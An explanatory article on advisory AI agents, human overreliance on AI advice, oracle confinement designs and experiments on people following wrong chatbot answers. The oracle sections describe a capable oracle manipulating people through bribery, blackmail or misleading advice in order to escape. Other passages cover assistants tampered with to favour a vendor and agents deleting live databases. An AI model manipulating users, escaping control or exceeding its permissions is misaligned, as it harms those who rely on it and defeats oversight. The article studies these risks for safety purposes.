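# Human reliance on AI advice as an indirect way for advisory agents to act

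## How can an agent that only gives advice affect the world?

An AI agent is a computer system, today almost always running on a large language model, that uses software tools to work through a task over several steps. Its tools determine what it can do to the world. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) surveys 177,436 published tools and sorts them into perception tools, which read data, reasoning tools, which analyse it, and action tools, which edit files, send emails, transfer money or steer machines. An agent without action tools can still search, compare, calculate and write, but nothing outside the conversation changes until somebody acts on the result.

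An *advisory agent* is an AI agent whose only output is text, analysis or a recommendation that a person may act on. A *direct agent* can carry out actions itself, such as sending, buying, deleting or deploying. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) compares two financial advisers, one that can only recommend trades and one that executes trades worth millions of dollars. The first can still affect the market through a client who follows its recommendations. The *indirect action channel* is the path by which an adviser's output changes the world through a person who follows it. The *human step* is the point on that path where the person reads the output and decides whether to act on it.

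Real systems can fall between advising and acting directly. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) treats "directness of impact", the extent to which a system affects the world with no human in between, as a matter of degree. An agent that fills in an order form and waits for one click of approval still leaves a human step, though a small one. Direct agents are also becoming more common. Stein estimates from download counts that action tools rose from 27% of tool use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Developers and firms therefore have to choose deliberately to limit an agent to advice, and it matters how much safety they gain by doing so.

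### From a report to a loss

Suppose a firm making food-processing machines needs a new supplier of rubber seals. The purchasing manager gives the job to a deep-research agent, an advisory agent that searches many sources over several steps and returns a long report with citations. The fourteen-page report ranks supplier B first of three, partly because the agent credits B's seals with a food-contact certificate that belongs to another company with a similar name. The manager reads the one-page summary, finds the reasoning sound and signs a two-year contract. Four months later a customer's inspector rejects the machines, and the firm pays to replace every seal.

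Five links join the mistake to the loss: output, reading, belief, decision and effect. The error has to get through all of them.

The *output* is the report. Errors are easiest to stop here, before anyone has seen them. A second model can compare each claim with its citation, or the agent can flag claims that rest on a single source. These checks may well miss this mistake, since the certificate is genuine but belongs to the wrong company.

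At the *reading* link, the manager could open the cited certificate and notice an unfamiliar address. Someone who reads only the summary would miss both the address and any caveat on page nine.

*Belief* is what the reader concludes from the report. Other knowledge can keep the reader from believing an error. For example, a colleague may remember that supplier B never sold to the food industry, or the price may look too low for certified seals. A manager new to the trade can judge the report by little except how plausible it sounds.

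People can believe a claim and still not act on it, so the decision is a separate step. The firm's purchasing rules may require suppliers to send their certificates directly to the firm, or require a second signature. Such a rule works even when the manager is entirely convinced, though a second signature helps only if the signatory looks at something other than the same report.

After the contract is signed, the effect of the advice can still be small. A trial order, an inspection of the first delivery or a break clause would each have reduced the loss, even if nobody doubted the advice.

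In the human step, a person reads the advice, believes it and decides to act on it. If the firm gives the same agent access to its ordering system, the agent can place an order based on its mistaken ranking without any of this happening. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says agents pose an added danger because their failures can cause harm before anyone has a chance to intervene, whereas people can review a text. But the human step only provides opportunities to catch a mistake, and the manager in the story had several and took none.

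### When following advice is a mistake

*Reliance* means letting an AI output determine what one believes or does. It isn't wrong in itself, since the manager consulted the agent in order to rely on it. *Overreliance* is following AI advice that is wrong, and *underreliance* is rejecting AI advice that is right. The goal is appropriate reliance, which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) discusses as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly.

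Psychologists studied advice between people long before they studied advice from machines. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes their usual set-up, the judge-advisor framework, in which a "judge" receives advice from an "advisor" and decides what to do with it. Researchers typically measured how readily the judge accepted the advice, but acceptance alone cannot show whether the judge evaluated it. The *follow rate*, the share of cases in which people adopt the advice they receive, has the same limitation unless researchers report it separately for right and wrong advice.

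A made-up case shows why. An agent gives 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right and 20 wrong, to four readers.

| Reader | Right advice followed (of 80) | Wrong advice followed (of 20) | Overall follow rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 80 | 20 | 100% |
| Rejects everything | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Follows three in four at random | 60 | 15 | 75% |
| Checks, with some slips | 72 | 3 | 75% |

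The random follower and the checker follow recommendations equally often, but the random follower acts on five times as many wrong ones. A reader can avoid overreliance by rejecting everything, or underreliance by accepting everything, without telling good advice from bad. A good final score doesn't prove that the reader can tell the difference either. The reader who accepts everything acts on right advice 80% of the time, which may be better than that person could do alone. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* classes this behaviour as compliance, because the accuracy comes from the system and the person does nothing to guard against its errors.

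A more precise method records what a person would have done without the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) compares each person's answers before and after the advice. If the initial answer was right and the advice wrong, keeping the answer is correct self-reliance and switching is over-reliance. If the initial answer was wrong and the advice right, switching is correct reliance on the AI and keeping the answer is incorrect self-reliance. The method isolates what the advice changed, since somebody who would have picked the wrong supplier anyway lost nothing by hearing it recommended. But it requires a first answer, which the purchasing manager never had, because in work of that kind people start from the report.

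There is also some disagreement about how to define overreliance. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) counts reliance as excessive when people trust AI output that is worse than what they would have produced alone. By that standard, a manager who follows a flawed report is not overrelying if the manager's own research would have been worse, but a simpler standard would count following any wrong advice as overreliance. The simpler standard is better for studying what bad advice gets past the person who acts on it, while the comparative one is better for judging whether the firm should have used the agent at all.

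Rejecting correct advice and acting on incorrect advice can also do different amounts of harm. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) considers ASHAs, community health workers in India, who can ask a chatbot questions. A worker who rejects a correct answer falls back on her training, supervisors and peers, so at worst the chatbot has not helped. A worker who acts on an incorrect answer may give the wrong dose. The paper concludes that designers should guard against overreliance first. That conclusion depends on workers having a sound fallback. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* gives the contrasting example of a doctor who rejects an accurate AI diagnosis, resulting in deaths that the diagnosis could have prevented.

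*Automation bias* is the tendency to favour an automated recommendation over other available evidence. It is one cause of overreliance, but a careful reader can also follow wrong advice when no contrary evidence is at hand. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, an article on hiring software, quotes the definition by Mosier and colleagues, in which automated cues become "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The definition covers two kinds of error. A commission error is following a wrong directive, as when the manager signs with supplier B. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. If the report had left out a pending lawsuit against supplier B, and the manager had therefore never looked for one, that would have been an omission error. Follow rates capture only commission errors, because an omission leaves no advice to accept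 or reject, so they may understate how much an advisory agent affects what people do.

### Three sources of harm

The mistaken certificate is an *honest error*, meaning that nobody wanted the report to be wrong. Language models state falsehoods and make basic reasoning errors, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists cases that reached people as advice, including nonexistent court precedents and an invented reduced fare for bereaved passengers. The human step has its best chance of catching honest errors because some source contradicts the false claim, and a reader who looks can find it.

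*Advice shaped by someone else's interest* is harder to catch. Microsoft (2026) describes a hypothetical chief financial officer who asks an AI assistant to research cloud providers for a major investment. The assistant returns a detailed analysis that strongly favours one provider, because someone has tampered with the assistant beforehand. As the technology outlet Cloud Wars retells the story, the company then commits millions to a multi-year contract. Microsoft found real attempts by 31 companies across 14 industries to bias assistants in this way, and has added defences to its own assistant. An agent can favour a supplier without saying anything false, through the criteria it chooses, the order of its list or the facts it leaves out. Its citations can all be accurate, so the way to detect the slant is to compare its advice with advice from a source that does not share the interest.

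The remaining source of harm is accurate advice that changes the outcome it describes. This is a case of performative prediction, which *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) explains as a prediction that can alter the reality it is about. *Performative Prediction* (2023) recounts an early version of the idea from the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who held that an economic forecast with enough authority and reach would change economic activity and so invalidate itself. Some predictions do defeat themselves. For example, when drivers hear that a jam is expected on one road and enough of them take another, the jam never forms. Other predictions fulfil themselves, as when a research agent warns that a supplier may run out of cash, and so many buyers cancel their orders in response that it does.

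Later scholars answered Morgenstern that a forecast can in principle match the outcome it causes, as long as outcomes vary continuously with forecasts. But an accurate forecast can still cause a bad outcome. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) shows this with a hypothetical hospital that has been giving palliative radiotherapy to all its end-stage cancer patients. To spare some of them the side effects, the hospital decides to treat only those who will probably live longest, and builds a model that predicts six-month survival from the growth rate of the tumour. The model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours will die sooner, so the doctors stop treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the patients who lose the treatment are the ones it was helping.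 They now die earlier than before, and the survival gap between the two groups widens.

The usual test of such a model hides the harm. It measures the AUC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen patient who survives above one who does not. Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC after deployment is at least as high as before, and harmful if some group of patients fares worse under the new treatment policy than under the old. The hospital's model is both, so it would pass a review of its accuracy. The researchers also prove, for the simple setting they study, that a model whose predicted probabilities match observed frequencies both before and after deployment has changed no outcomes, and was therefore useless for deciding whom to treat. A doctor who checks the hospital model's prediction against the patient records finds nothing wrong with it.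 To stop the harm, someone involved in the treatment decision has to ask how the treatment affects each group, which the prediction does not show.

### Two positions

On one view, removing an agent's power to act removes most of the risk, because a person decides what to do. Stein argues that the language model determines how prone an agent is to misbehave, but its tools determine whether that tendency leads to harmful action. Agents have deleted live databases and exposed patient records because they had tools for irreversible acts; an agent with only reasoning tools can deceive its users but cannot act. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain observations and answer questions with probabilities instead of pursuing goals, on the grounds that understanding is intrinsically safer than acting. The idea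 has a long history in the debate over oracles, systems that only answer questions.

Bengio and colleagues do not think it is enough for a system to lack tools, though. To prevent self-fulfilling predictions, they suggest that the system answer as if it did not exist or had no effect on the world, and that another copy of it withhold answers that would improperly influence, for example, an election.

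The opposing view is that much of the risk moves to the person who follows the advice. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, starts from the common-sense premise that one is always free to ignore an adviser, and objects that this freedom belongs to a single exchange, while safety has to hold over a whole relationship. A driver who asks an assistant for directions finds them reliable, stops checking, and after a year cannot reconstruct the route alone. Oberman represents the situation with a number ε, the share of a person's behaviour that currently follows the advice:

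next state ~ (1 − ε) · T₀ + ε · D

T₀ stands for what happens when people do what they would have done anyway, and D for what happens when they follow the message. At ε = 0, the adviser has no effect on the world. At ε = 1, it is a direct agent acting through a human body, without needing any tools. Oberman considers keeping a human in the loop a weak safeguard then, because "the human is the channel".

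The standard description of clinical AI is that the system advises and the professional decides. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* questions whether this fits a junior doctor in a busy emergency department. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* rates agents' power to affect the world on a scale from 0 to 5. An agent that only observes scores 0, but ChatGPT-3.5, which could only converse, scores 2 because its answers can influence what people think and decide. An agent with comprehensive influence exerted entirely through people would score 4, the same as one with intermediate control over physical things. The paper offers these scores as rough heuristics.

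Some official texts recognise both that people can reject a system's advice and that they may rely on it too much. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to disregard or override its output and that they stay aware of automation bias, particularly when the system provides information or recommendations for human decisions. These requirements do not apply yet. An annotated edition of *Article 14* gives 2 December 2027 as the earliest date on which they will.

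Much of the disagreement depends on measured quantities, especially how often people follow wrong advice. Let e be the share of recommendations that are wrong, w the share of wrong recommendations that people follow, and s the share of resulting mistakes that later safeguards stop, such as the inspection of a first delivery. The share of all recommendations that end in harm is then e × w × (1 − s). For an agent that executes its own recommendations, w is 1. Compared with that agent, having a person decide removes nine-tenths of the harm if people follow one wrong recommendation in ten, but only one-tenth if they follow nine in ten.

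The product is only a first approximation. It weights all errors equally, although the errors people notice may not be the most harmful ones. It also leaves out the hospital's accurate model, and the driver who infers from a recommended turn that there is traffic ahead and takes a third road, influenced by the advice without following it. And a firm could reduce w to zero by ignoring its agent altogether, but it would then lose the benefit of every correct recommendation. A low w therefore supports the first view only where people still follow most of the correct advice.

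## Why are systems that only answer questions thought to be safer?

The proposal to confine a powerful AI to answering questions predates today's language models and concerned systems far more capable than a research assistant. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, see no strong reason to treat human intelligence as an upper limit for machines. A system far more intelligent than humans would have great power to direct the future, and it would use that power to pursue its goals even if they were flawed. Giving such a system the right goals had already proved harder than expected. The three researchers therefore examined a narrower design, an oracle, which only answers questions.

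Confining an AI to answering questions is attractive because it postpones the problem of giving it good goals. An oracle with bad goals still needs a person to carry them out, and that person can refuse. Some answers are also hard to find but easy to check. Splitting a very large number into two primes can take enormous computing power, but anyone can multiply the primes to check the answer. Gwern Branwen notes in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, citing Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence*, that when checking takes a lot of work, people can check a random sample of answers.

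Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom nevertheless concluded only that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI, and would still be potentially dangerous. Even a well-contained oracle has to give people answers. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) lists ways a capable oracle might use those answers to gain more control: feigned benevolence, bribery, blackmail, or advice whose distant effects lead to its release. It also mentions informal games in which one person played the oracle and tried to persuade another, playing the supervisor, to let it out. The "oracles" won surprisingly often. Because people played both parts, the games are evidence that a supervisor can give in, but they provide little evidence of how often a machine would succeed.

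As Branwen summarises him, Bostrom worries that an oracle rewarded for correct answers could draw its users towards easy, useless questions. He also worries that it could use its answers to make the world simpler, and so easier to predict. The oracle could do either without escaping its confinement.

### Tools without goals

All these dangers presuppose an oracle that is trying to achieve something. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, disputed this assumption in a critique addressed to the Singularity Institute, a group working on how to give AI safe goals. Karnofsky (2012), reposted as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, uses Google Maps as an example. The program scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. It has no goal that tricking the driver would serve, and a driver who dislikes the route can change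 the settings or ignore it.

Karnofsky describes tools and agents as programs that both start by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given a fixed set of data. An agent then executes that action, while a tool gives the user a summary of the calculation, including the likely intermediate results and other options that scored well. If programmers can separate the calculation from the step that follows it, they can replace "execute" with "display". A tool might misinterpret a question and rank the wrong option first, but Karnofsky saw no reason to expect deliberate deception, because a tool's instructions don't reward it for what the user does next.

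He also answered the objection that a tool would need to act to collect data. He said it could report which data it lacked and why, and people could decide whether to collect them. Others had told him that developers would build agents anyway, to gain power before their rivals. He replied that anyone that reckless would also ignore research on safe goals, so the remedy was security against such people.

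Branwen doubts that AI systems that only advise people can stay competitive. If a human check takes up half the time of a process, speeding up everything else can at most double the overall speed, so the better the AI becomes, the more a firm gains by removing the person. "Advanced chess", in which people play with computer help, shows how the human role can shrink as programs improve. Grandmasters at first chose most moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked among the program's suggestions. From around 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, and some were as trivial as a misclick.

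Agency may also make a system more intelligent. A system that can choose which data to examine, how long to compute and which experiment to run can learn more from the same resources than one that can't. An agent can always behave like a tool by declining to act, so with enough experience to learn when to decline, it should do at least as well as a tool.

The prediction that firms will abandon tools has held up. The rise in action tools that Stein estimates fits it, and even deep-research agents choose their own searches instead of working from the fixed data set that Karnofsky had in mind. But the prediction doesn't show that a tool is unsafe while firms still use it. Other points in the essay bear on whether tools are safe. Users check less as their trust grows, and a summary can leave out the one drawback that people would have minded. Even Google Maps changes traffic, because many drivers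 act on its routes. When each driver takes the route that is individually fastest, everyone's journey can become slower, an effect known as Braess's paradox, even though no driver chose that result and each was free to ignore the directions.

Language models also weaken the case for tools, because Karnofsky's argument depends on a scoring step that programmers wrote and can inspect. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that a model trained to imitate human writing may also pick up human drives. Developers then commonly train the model further on human ratings, which means that even an adviser with no action tools has been selected by how its answers affect the people who rate them.

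### Taking away the reward for influence

Armstrong and O'Rourke try to make an oracle safe under pessimistic assumptions: it is arbitrarily intelligent, it picks whatever answer earns the most reward, escape would earn the maximum reward, and at least one possible answer would lead to escape. Under these assumptions, an ordinary oracle gives that answer. Switching it off before anyone reads its output would remove its incentive to try to escape, but would also remove its incentive to be useful.

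Their *counterfactual oracle* gets its reward only on occasions when nobody reads the answer. Someone asks a question about a measurable quantity, such as a company's share price in three months, and the oracle produces a number. A random draw then decides what happens to it. Usually the system shuts the oracle down with a reward of zero, and only afterwards do people read the answer. Occasionally the draw triggers an "erasure": people never see the answer, and an automatic system waits three months, looks up the price and rewards the oracle for accuracy. The reward is

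reward = I × S(F, o)

where I is 1 in an erasure and 0 otherwise, F is the true value, o is the answer, and S is a *proper scoring rule*, a score with the highest expected value when the answer equals the expected value of F. Minus the squared error is one such rule. An answer that manipulates its readers earns nothing, because the oracle earns nothing whenever it has readers. Its best policy is to state what it expects to happen if nobody sees the answer.

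This removes the incentive to manipulate, provided that the automatic scorer cannot itself be manipulated, but it allows only a narrow range of questions. Doctors can ask whether a medical treatment will work only if they are prepared to test it even when the answer is erased before they see it. The purchasing manager could ask what share of supplier B's seals will fail inspection only if the firm would order and inspect some of them regardless. People also cannot put the question to a second oracle after an erasure, because the first could then anticipate that they will still get an answer. If one question in a hundred ends in erasure, the oracle gets feedback on only that one.

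An answer can also turn out wrong because people read it and react. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If the forecast was erased before anyone read it, the company earned a fixed base profit. If the forecast was public, investors and customers reacted to it, and the company earned 70% of the base profit plus 60% of the forecast. The network learned to predict profits perfectly when its forecasts were erased, but it continued to make errors when they were public. For a company with a base profit of 6, it forecast 6, and the company then made 7.8. A public forecast would have had to be 10.5 to come true.

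The other design, the *low-bandwidth oracle*, limits what the oracle can transmit. People draw up a list of permitted answers, each of which they are confident is harmless on its own, and the oracle picks one. In the extreme case, the list is just "yes" and "no". People act on the answer, and the oracle then receives a reward based on the result. For example, if the oracle has to pick the company whose shares will do best next week, choosing the top performer might score 1, the worst 0, and any other something in between. The reward must depend on that one answer alone, because an oracle rewarded over a long series of answers could spread a dangerous message across many harmless-looking pieces.

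Limiting an oracle to a short list of possible answers leaves it little room for persuasion, and it allows questions that the counterfactual design cannot handle. For example, a funder looking for the most promising research project could support both the oracle's choice and one picked at random, then reward the oracle for how much better its choice turns out. But somebody has to know the possible answers in advance. If people trust messages of at most five bits, the oracle can choose among only 32 answers, and a question with 1,024 possible answers needs ten bits. Splitting the ten-bit answer between two oracles is safe only if people can verify and reward the first half before they ask for the second. Otherwise, each oracle could supply half of a harmful message.

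Limiting an oracle to a short list of answers protects against persuasion by removing supporting material, but a careful reader would need that material to catch an honest mistake. A manager who is told only "supplier B" has no certificate to open and no reasoning to question.

### When the accurate forecast does the damage

People read every answer a low-bandwidth oracle gives, so an answer can help bring about what it predicts. Armstrong and O'Rourke advise against asking questions where naming an unlikely outcome makes it likely. For example, predicting a bank run could cause one, because savers may withdraw their money if they expect others to.

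Suppose a bank has a 5% chance of a run next month if nobody publishes a forecast. If someone publishes a forecast p, frightened savers raise the true chance to

0.05 + 0.9p

A forecaster who publishes the original 5% is now wrong, because the true chance has become 9.5%. Correcting the forecast to 9.5% pushes the chance to 13.55%. If the forecaster keeps revising and the savers keep responding, the forecast passes 44% after twenty revisions. It settles only where the forecast equals the chance it creates:

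p = 0.05 + 0.9p, so 0.1p = 0.05 and p = 0.5

Fifty per cent is the only accurate public forecast, and publishing it makes a bank run ten times as likely as publishing nothing. Bengio and colleagues, who draw on work on performative prediction by Perdomo and others (2020), state the general condition that a released forecast should still be the system's forecast once the system accounts for the effect of releasing it. They add that several forecasts may meet this condition, or none. The condition concerns only accuracy, so it would be met just as well if the forecast calmed savers.

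Rewarding the forecaster for its score makes matters worse. Suppose the penalty is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting a run as 1 and no run as 0. When forecasts don't influence the outcome, stating the true chance minimises the expected penalty. Here the forecast does influence the outcome, and the expected penalty for a forecast of p is 0.05 + 0.8p − 0.8p². This is highest, at 0.25, for the accurate forecast of 50%. It falls to 0.05 for a forecast of 0%, which leaves the chance of a run at 5%, and also for a forecast of 100%, which raises that chance to 95%. Training on this penalty would move a system away from the accurate forecast towards one extreme or the other, without favouring the harmless one. This is Bostrom's worry about making the world easier to predict, and it arises even if the system has no wish to escape.

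The counterfactual oracle would forecast 5%. That figure is a little too low once published, but it does far less damage than the accurate one, and readers who know how the oracle works can understand it as the chance of a run if nobody had heard the forecast.

### Training a predictor with no stake in the outcome

Both oracle designs start with a system that would manipulate people if doing so were to its advantage. The "Scientist AI" that Bengio, Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2025 was meant to lack that inclination from the start. The 2026 paper works out how training might achieve this for the Scientist AI's central component, a Predictor that takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true.

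Before training, a preliminary stage turns most texts in the training data into records of who said what. For example, the Flat Earth Society's claim that the Earth accelerates upwards is recorded as the fact that this claim appeared in the society's FAQ in 2025. Whether the claim is true is a separate, hidden variable, which the Predictor has to estimate to explain the records as a whole. Only direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements are recorded as facts about the world. Likewise, a text full of ambition or deceit becomes evidence about its author, which is meant to stop the Predictor from simply learning to write like that author.

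Training then pushes the Predictor towards the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from a set of starting assumptions and the fixed data. Nothing that happens after an answer goes out feeds back into that training run. Developers are also barred from choosing between two versions based on how their published forecasts turned out. Bengio and colleagues call such training *consequence-invariant*, meaning that swapping two equally probable futures would not change how the training proceeds. In the bank example, the Predictor would gain nothing from a bank run, because what happens at the bank never affects its score. The scheme also needs no erasures, so no answers have to be withheld from readers.

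A harmful Predictor might still arise by accident. The paper's main theorem limits that probability:

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group of Predictors that fit the target about equally well before training. C is the largest factor by which training can raise that share. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the limit would be one in 10,000. The argument that R is tiny rests on the idea that serious harm takes many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues imagine a Predictor that screens the replies of a mental-health chatbot. To cause severe harm to 100 users, it might have to pass a dangerous reply 100 times for each of them. If one Predictor in a hundred made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They offer this figure only to give a sense of scale. The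 theorem does not assume independence, since a single blind spot, say about one kind of distress, could produce many of those errors together.

The theorem is simple algebra once we assume that C exists. The guarantee therefore depends on C and R being small, and neither can be calculated directly in practice. The wider argument also requires that the starting assumptions and the data not be slanted towards some outcome, and that the Predictor interpret a statement roughly as the person asking does. The paper gives requirements for the stage that prepares the data, but no finished method. It also specifies that the Predictor should not start from an existing language model, so the guarantee does not apply to the advisory agents now in use.

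The paper concedes that releasing a prediction is an action that can change later events when people act on it, and it requires the Predictor to forecast those changes. This differs from the 2025 suggestion that the system should answer as if it had no effect on the world. The bank forecast would be 5% under the earlier rule, but the later rule would produce either a forecast of 50% or no forecast.

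A separate program around the Predictor decides which answers to release. It queries the Predictor for the probability of a specified harm with and without the answer's release, and withholds the answer if the difference is too large. It measures the difference in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the chance that something happens to the chance that it doesn't. If publishing the bank forecast raised the chance of a bank run from 5% to 50%, the log-odds would rise by about 2.9, so a limit of 1 would block publication. This works only if the designers listed a bank run as a harm. When several forecasts would each prove accurate if released, the program may choose the one with the least predicted harm. Its choices therefore reflect someone's preference about the outcome, but that preference is written in code that people can read and audit.

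Withholding an answer is a safe default only where doing nothing is safe. Bengio and colleagues say that cases where not answering is itself risky need separate analysis, and a doctor waiting for a diagnosis is one such case. They also acknowledge that many answers, each acceptable alone, could add up to a large effect, so somebody has to check the whole series. Oberman's model of influence that grows with use describes one way such an effect could build up. The guarantee covers harm from goals hidden inside the Predictor, but not misuse or mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. For example, a Predictor without any goal about who wins the contract could still mistakenly credit supplier B with another company's certificate.

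## How often do people follow AI advice that is wrong?

An adviser with no incentive to manipulate its readers will still make mistakes, and the outcome then depends on whether the reader notices. In ordinary use, nobody records which answers were wrong, so psychologists measure how often people notice by deliberately adding mistakes to the advice.

Shaw and Nave (2026) studied this question in three preregistered experiments with 1,372 people, reported in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. They used the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles in which a wrong answer comes to mind first. In the best-known puzzle from the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

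In the first experiment, 359 people each tried seven such puzzles in a university laboratory. Of these, 121 worked alone. The other 238 had a GPT-4o chatbot beside each puzzle, which they could ignore, consult or question at length. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, at random, with a short explanation each time. Participants were free to enter any answer.

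Participants consulted the chatbot on slightly more than half of the puzzles. Those who consulted it adopted its answer 92.7% of the time when it was right and 79.8% when it was wrong. People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. With the chatbot available, participants solved 71.0% of the puzzles on which it was right and 31.5% of those on which it was wrong. These last two figures include people who never opened the chat.

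Access to the chatbot also made people more confident. They rated their confidence at 77 out of 100, compared with 65 for those working alone, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Participants who happened to be given more wrong answers by the chatbot were not significantly less confident than the rest.

Shaw and Nave call this behaviour "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, and they count every adoption of a wrong answer as an instance. That goes a little beyond what they measured, because the planted mistakes were the ones people commonly make on these puzzles. A participant could have worked on a puzzle, made the usual mistake and then found that the chatbot agreed.

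### How many mistakes did the advice cause?

People working alone got 54% of the puzzles wrong, so many of those who followed wrong advice would have failed without it. The accuracy figures allow a rough estimate of how many. When the chatbot was wrong, accuracy was 14.3 percentage points lower than among people working alone, but participants had consulted it on only 52.8% of those puzzles. If an unopened chat window made no difference, the whole drop came from the consultations:

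14.3 ÷ 0.528 ≈ 27 percentage points

The assumption is reasonable because in the second experiment, people who hardly used the chatbot scored about the same as people without one. In 100 consultations where the chatbot was wrong, then, about 80 people adopted its answer, but the advice caused only about 27 extra mistakes. Most of the others who adopted it would probably have been wrong anyway.

To choose between an advisory agent and a direct one, a person would compare the 80 with 100, because a direct agent would have carried out every mistake. The 27 is the relevant number for deciding whether to use an adviser at all.

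People who reject wrong advice sometimes still get the answer wrong. Across the three experiments, when people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they adopted its answer 73.2% of the time. They rejected it and solved the puzzle 19.7% of the time, and rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong 7.1% of the time.

### Answering instead of saying "I don't know"

A person who doubts an answer can also decline to give one. Outside a laboratory, that often means waiting or asking somebody else, either of which can stop a mistake from having any effect. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether people still decline to answer when a chatbot offers them an answer.

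In five experiments with 3,132 people in total, each participant received six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. Online texts rarely mention such details, and the language model in the study, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got them wrong. Participants could leave any question blank or write that they did not know.

In the first experiment, people without the chatbot declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could consult it declined 6%. The chatbot had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with stored wrong answers. This time, people declined 44% of the questions without the chatbot and 3% with it. In the last experiment, the advice appeared automatically. When they weren't paid for accuracy, people who saw the advice declined 1% of the questions, compared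 with 35% among those who saw none.

The third numbered study, with 843 people, shows what happened to the questions that people would otherwise have left unanswered. Some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. The last column below is the remainder after subtracting the two reported shares.

| Condition | Right | Declined to answer | Wrong |
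|---|---|---|---|
| No chatbot, no payment | 28% | 32% | 40% |
| Chatbot, no payment | 11% | 2% | 87% |
| No chatbot, payment | 27% | 41% | 32% |
| Chatbot, payment | 16% | 8% | 76% |

Without payment, access to the chatbot raised the share of wrong answers by 47 percentage points, while the share of questions people declined fell by 30 points and the share they got right fell by 17. Counting only right answers that turned wrong would therefore miss most of the additional mistakes. A wrong answer doesn't always mean someone followed the advice, since they could have rejected it and then guessed badly, but the comparison with people who had no chatbot accounts for ordinary bad guesses.

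Across the three experiments that varied payment, unpaid participants were right 27.5% of the time without the chatbot and 9.2% with it. In one of these experiments, participants also rated their confidence in each answer. Unpaid participants' average confidence was 29.6 out of 100 without the chatbot and 75.9 with it.

That confidence helps explain why paying for accuracy did not restore people's willingness to decline to answer. When a wrong answer loses as much money as a right one earns, answering is worthwhile whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. Paid participants with the chatbot were right only 17% of the time, but they rated their confidence at 73.5, so answering made sense by their own estimate.

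### Payment, time pressure and personal traits

Payment helped somewhat in the experiment shown in the table, reducing average chatbot use from 5.3 to 4.5 of the six questions. It also raised accuracy among people with the chatbot from 11% to 16%, but paid participants without the chatbot reached 27%. Under the payment rule, people with the chatbot lost an average of about 36 cents in total, and people without it lost about 3 cents. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that access to AI would weaken the effect of payment on people's willingness to decline, but none of their three tests supported this.

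Shaw and Nave found a larger change in their third experiment, which involved 450 people online. One group earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they had been right. They followed wrong advice 58% of the time, compared with 80% in the group without payment or feedback, but followed right advice slightly more often (92% compared with 88%). So they were better at telling right advice from wrong, not just more suspicious of the chatbot.

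The experiment cannot separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback, and immediate feedback is rare outside a laboratory. The purchasing manager who chose supplier B, for example, learned of the mistake four months later. Even with the money and feedback, people solved only 45.5% of the puzzles when the chatbot was wrong, compared with 64.2% when they had no chatbot.

These results probably differ partly because the tasks do. A person can find the mistake in the bat-and-ball puzzle by thinking harder, but can't work out the colour of a turtle in a film they have never seen. Payment and feedback together raised unaided accuracy on the puzzles from 42% to 64%, while payment did not improve unaided accuracy in two of the three film experiments that included it. Motivation seems to protect people mainly when they can check the advice.

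In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, with 485 people, time pressure did not increase how often chatbot users followed wrong advice. Some participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle, which cut unaided accuracy from 47% to 33%. People who consulted the chatbot followed wrong advice 72% of the time with the limit and 75% without it. They followed right advice 67% of the time with the limit and 80% without it. The limit may have made people less able to tell good advice from bad, but that change was not statistically significant.

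Correct advice was especially useful when time was short. With a time limit, people who used the chatbot at least twice solved 71% of the puzzles it got right, compared with 47% for people working alone with unlimited time. They solved 12% of the puzzles it got wrong.

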